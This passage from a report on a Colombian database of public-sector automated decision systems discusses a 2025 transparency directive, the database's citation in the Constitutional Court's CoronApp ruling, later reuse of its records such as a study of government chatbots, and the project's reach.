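Public bodies must disclose more about higher-risk systems, which include those that allocate benefits or jobs, predict crime or fraud, profile people or diagnose disease. They must explain in general terms which factors the system uses and why they need it, and publish the main findings of a pre-launch impact analysis. Audits after launch are optional, but a body that commissions one must release the results. The rules for benefit systems seem to fit the income algorithm exactly, but a directive cannot override a statute,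 so Article 70 probably keeps that algorithm confidential.

The directive also covers requests like Upegui's. A body that receives a request for source code must decide case by case whether to release the code or give a meaningful explanation instead. Anyone who receives the code must agree in writing not to sell it, misuse it or pass it off as their own. A body that suspends a system must now announce this within three months and give its reasons.

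Finally, all these bodies must complete an annual survey about their systems. The three institutions are to publish the combined results every March, with a data file on the open data platform. These results would be the closest Colombia has come to an official national register. The first were due in March 2026, but it is unclear whether they have appeared.

Some bodies have begun to comply. The central bank, the Banco de la República, offers a downloadable inventory of its algorithmic systems on a page last modified in March 2026. The Agency for Territorial Renewal has published a statement that it uses no such systems, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Declaration* (2026), an entry in the Universidad de los Andes' collection of AI guidelines. The statement is informative because a body's absence from the researchers' database could mean either that it uses no such systems or that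 nobody has found them yet.

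## Who has used the database, and how was it received?

People outside the project have mostly cited the database, and few have used its records in new work. Its influence on decisions is harder to establish, because that requires a document in which the decision-maker names the database or the team's writing as a source. Colombian officials have produced such documents, but in them the officials borrowed the team's definitions more than its data.

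### Article 19's report

González Mejía and Chan Chan (2024) compare transparency law in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico in *Towards Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector in Latin America*, a report for Article 19, which defends freedom of expression and information. A law firm in each country answered their questionnaire. According to the preface, the report does not examine where governments use algorithms because researchers had already studied this in Colombia and Mexico. For Colombia, it cites Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena's 2023 article.

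The preface cites the article only to explain the report's scope and uses none of its figures. Still, it presents the Colombian question as largely answered, which gives the 2023 database too much credit, since it had missed many running systems.

### What the Constitutional Court took

The most prominent citation is in the CoronApp ruling of February 2025. The Corte Constitucional wrote that Colombian public bodies had adopted at least 111 automated decision systems, counting both those in operation and those being tested. The court took the figure from the 2023 article by David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez, and it matches the count of active systems in the 2023 database.

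The Court's figure was out of date by then. The March 2025 version of the database had 338 active systems, three times as many. The Court's sentence is still true because it says "at least", but anyone who relies on the ruling for a count will badly underestimate how many of these systems the state uses.

The number also fits poorly with the Court's description of an ADS. The judges describe a tool that uses an algorithm to make a decision, such as a ranking or a score, or to help a person make one, and they link such tools to AI. The database is broader, and some of the 111 systems may be chatbots that only return stored answers.

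None of this affected the outcome of the CoronApp case. Upegui won because the authorities had not proved that disclosure would cause harm. The Court mentions the 111 systems in a passage on how quickly governments are adopting such software, and a different count would presumably not have changed its decision.

The article mattered more for its definition of algorithmic transparency. A footnote in the ruling lists it among five publications from which the judges took their own definition. The Procuraduría General de la Nación and Defensoría del Pueblo then copied the Court's definition into their directive of September 2025, so wording that the team helped to supply is now part of the standards for every public body in Colombia.

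The Court distinguishes perfect from meaningful transparency, as the article does, but names no source. It may have borrowed this idea from the article too, but the article took it from Brauneis and Goodman, so the judges could easily have found it elsewhere.

### The directive and the procurement agency

The directive takes its definitions of proactive and reactive transparency from Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena's report for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international body of governments and experts. Both definitions are quotations from earlier scholars in that report, so the drafters used it much like a literature review.

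The drafters took their definition of an ADS from the Canadian government's directive on automated decisions, which covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers. They then used a list from GobLab, the Chilean laboratory that had advised the Colombian researchers, to exclude software such as open data portals, programs that only store or process data, and systems for administration, payments and planning.

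These exclusions should keep accounting packages, which public bodies reported in 2022, out of the new annual survey. They could also keep out some of the rule-based programs in the researchers' database, since 19% of its active systems support internal management. The exclusions don't affect AI systems, because the directive covers everything that uses AI. An official register could therefore be shorter than the researchers' list even if every public body complied.

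The directive's recitals and definitions don't mention the database or any of its counts, but they divide chatbots into those based on RPA and those that use AI, as the database does. The drafters may have known the team's work on this point, but they cite no source for the distinction.

*Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial* (Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the national procurement agency that aimed to identify state contracts from 2020 to 2024 with AI components, such as machine learning, data mining or chatbots. The 2025 national AI policy, CONPES 4144, called for the agency to produce legal guidelines on buying AI, and the study is meant to inform them. Its introduction relies on policy documents and official estimates and does not mention the database.

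The two sources would complement each other, since contracts contain prices, which the database mostly lacks, and the database can include software that public bodies wrote themselves rather than bought. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues cite an official estimate that only about 40% of the value of Colombian public contracting goes through electronic platforms, which may be one reason Gutiérrez's team found procurement records for so few systems.

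### Who has reused the records?

The clearest outside reuse of the database is IRCAI's page on Chatico, Bogotá's virtual assistant. IRCAI names the database as the page's source and gives March 2025 as the date of access. It cites the dataset under its 2023 date, although a new version appeared that same month. IRCAI added its own labels, which describe Chatico as assisting, informing and empowering people. The page describes what the chatbot offers residents but includes no evidence of how well it works.

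Castellanos Sánchez examines Chatico more critically in a November 2025 student paper on government chatbots. She credits it with helping residents take part in drafting the city's development plan and sending them personalised replies about what became of their proposals. But she also checked it against the new directive and found that the city met 56% of the requirements, partly met 11% and did not meet 33%. Those percentages would fit the directive's list of nine basic facts if the city had published five, partly published one and left out three.

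Her paper is the most extensive reuse of the data, covering all 125 chatbots in the May 2025 version. It shows what the records can be used for but gives little evidence of how outsiders received them, because she is one of the database's three original authors.

The paper's figures on transparency are worse than those for the database as a whole.

| Public information on | Chatbots | All active systems |
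|---|---|---|
| Funder | 7% | 13% |
| Cost | 16% | 28% |
| Procurement | 11% | 14% |

The public is more likely to encounter chatbots than any other type of system, yet public bodies disclose less about who paid for them and how much. Chatbots also collect personal data more often (91% do, compared with 69% of all active systems). Castellanos Sánchez singles out one chatbot, LUCIA, for requesting sensitive information without apparent reason.

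Her abstract overstates Colombia's lead over the rest of Latin America in chatbots. It compares 125 in Colombia with 36 in Mexico and 15 in Brazil, but the Colombian figure includes rule-based chatbots, while the other two come from the project's regional repository, which lists only AI. The repository's figure for Colombia, which she gives later in the paper, is 42, so Colombia still comes first but leads Mexico by six chatbots instead of 89.

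Castellanos Sánchez also asks whether Colombia needs 125 separate chatbots. Argentina has a single chatbot, TINA, as an official information channel for the national state. She argues that a Colombian equivalent could cut costs, apply the same standards everywhere and make public scrutiny easier. Her point about scrutiny is convincing because citizens' groups could examine one system far more easily than 125. The savings are harder to judge because cost information is public for only about 20 of the chatbots. A national chatbot would also have to answer questions about local services and universities, which the central government does not run.

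### The Systems of Public Algorithms project

Since 18 March 2025 the database has been part of Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos (Systems of Public Algorithms), a project that the School of Government at the Universidad de los Andes developed and funds. The project started with three repositories, one on automated decision systems in Colombia and two on AI systems and AI regulation in Latin America and the Caribbean. In December 2025 it added a fourth, a free bilingual database of guidelines on AI in the public sector worldwide (Systems of Public Algorithms, 2025).

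| Repository | Mid-2025 | First anniversary, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems in Latin America and the Caribbean | 772 | more than 1,000 |
| AI regulation in Latin America and the Caribbean | 572 | more than 700 |
| ADS in Colombia | 400 | more than 400 |
| Guidelines on public-sector AI worldwide | – | more than 150 |

The Colombian list appears to have grown much less than the two regional ones, possibly because the team has turned to other countries, where it had searched less. Gutiérrez and colleagues report that Colombia had 259 of the 772 systems in the regional repository in mid-2025, more than Brazil and Mexico combined. Colombia has far fewer people than either country, so much of that lead probably reflects how long the team has been looking there. Country rankings based on the regional data would need to account for this.

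The project's audience has also grown. More than 70 people attended the launch in person. By mid-2025, the newsletter had over 400 subscribers from 22 countries. On its first anniversary, Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos reported about 9,000 active website users and more than 1,400 newsletter subscribers.

These are respectable numbers for a specialised academic site, but they cover the whole project, so someone who read only one page about Brazilian regulation could count as an active user. They don't measure how many visitors opened the Colombian database, downloaded it or used it in their work. They also don't identify how many users were officials, who could act on the findings, or journalists, who could investigate a particular system. Anyone who obtained the 2023 version from the Universidad del Rosario before the new site opened is excluded.

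### Gutiérrez's own policy work

Gutiérrez has brought the findings to international policy discussions himself. He co-led GPAI's project on algorithmic transparency in the public sector, which mapped the 83 repositories mentioned earlier. GPAI's *Transparencia algorítmica en el sector público* (2024) reviews the instruments governments use to disclose information about their algorithms, with a focus on repositories. The project released a draft in May 2024 and later updated it.

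GPAI's interest in the subject is weak evidence that outsiders value the Colombian database, because one of its authors helped to lead the project.

In 2025 Gutiérrez called for rules making disclosure mandatory. His Colombian findings support this, since the government's own repositories and earlier transparency duties had led to little disclosure. The Procuraduría General de la Nación and Defensoría del Pueblo issued a directive in September 2025 that is consistent with his proposal, but they cite the Constitutional Court's order as their reason, and nothing in the recitals suggests that his proposal led to the directive.

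Gutiérrez presented the same material in Buenos Aires in 2026. The sources listed in his slides, which the city government hosts on its website, include the GPAI report, his 2025 chapter on Colombia's repositories, the Systems of Public Algorithms project and a consultation paper on approaches to AI regulation around the world (Gutiérrez, 2026). The slides show that he is presenting the findings to officials in other countries, but not whether Buenos Aires changed anything as a result.

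### Has anyone criticised it?

No published criticism of the database's definition, its counts or the value of such repositories has come to light.

Covilla Martínez, who teaches administrative law at the Universidad Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, comes closest to challenging the database. His *Informe nacional de Colombia*, a study of the legal controls on algorithmic decisions by public authorities, cites the team's 2023 work to report that researchers had found more than a hundred uses of AI in Colombian public bodies. He then writes that the lack of an up-to-date national inventory makes it difficult to know the real extent of this use, or to evaluate its performance and risks.

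He was writing after July 2025, when the 400-system version was already public. He was right if he meant an official inventory, because the state had none, but if he meant any inventory, he had overlooked that version. His point about performance holds either way, since the 2025 version has no information on results for most systems.

Covilla Martínez also uses "automation" more narrowly than the database uses "ADS". He applies the word only when an algorithmic system replaces the official's part in an administrative task, whereas ADS includes systems that only help the official. In his reading of Colombian law, public bodies may automate the internal steps of a procedure, but no rule authorises them to automate both the procedure and the final decision. A database limited to fully automated decisions would leave out most of the lawful uses that interest him, including software that prepares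 a case for an official to decide. This is a good reason for the team's broader definition, although he does not discuss it.
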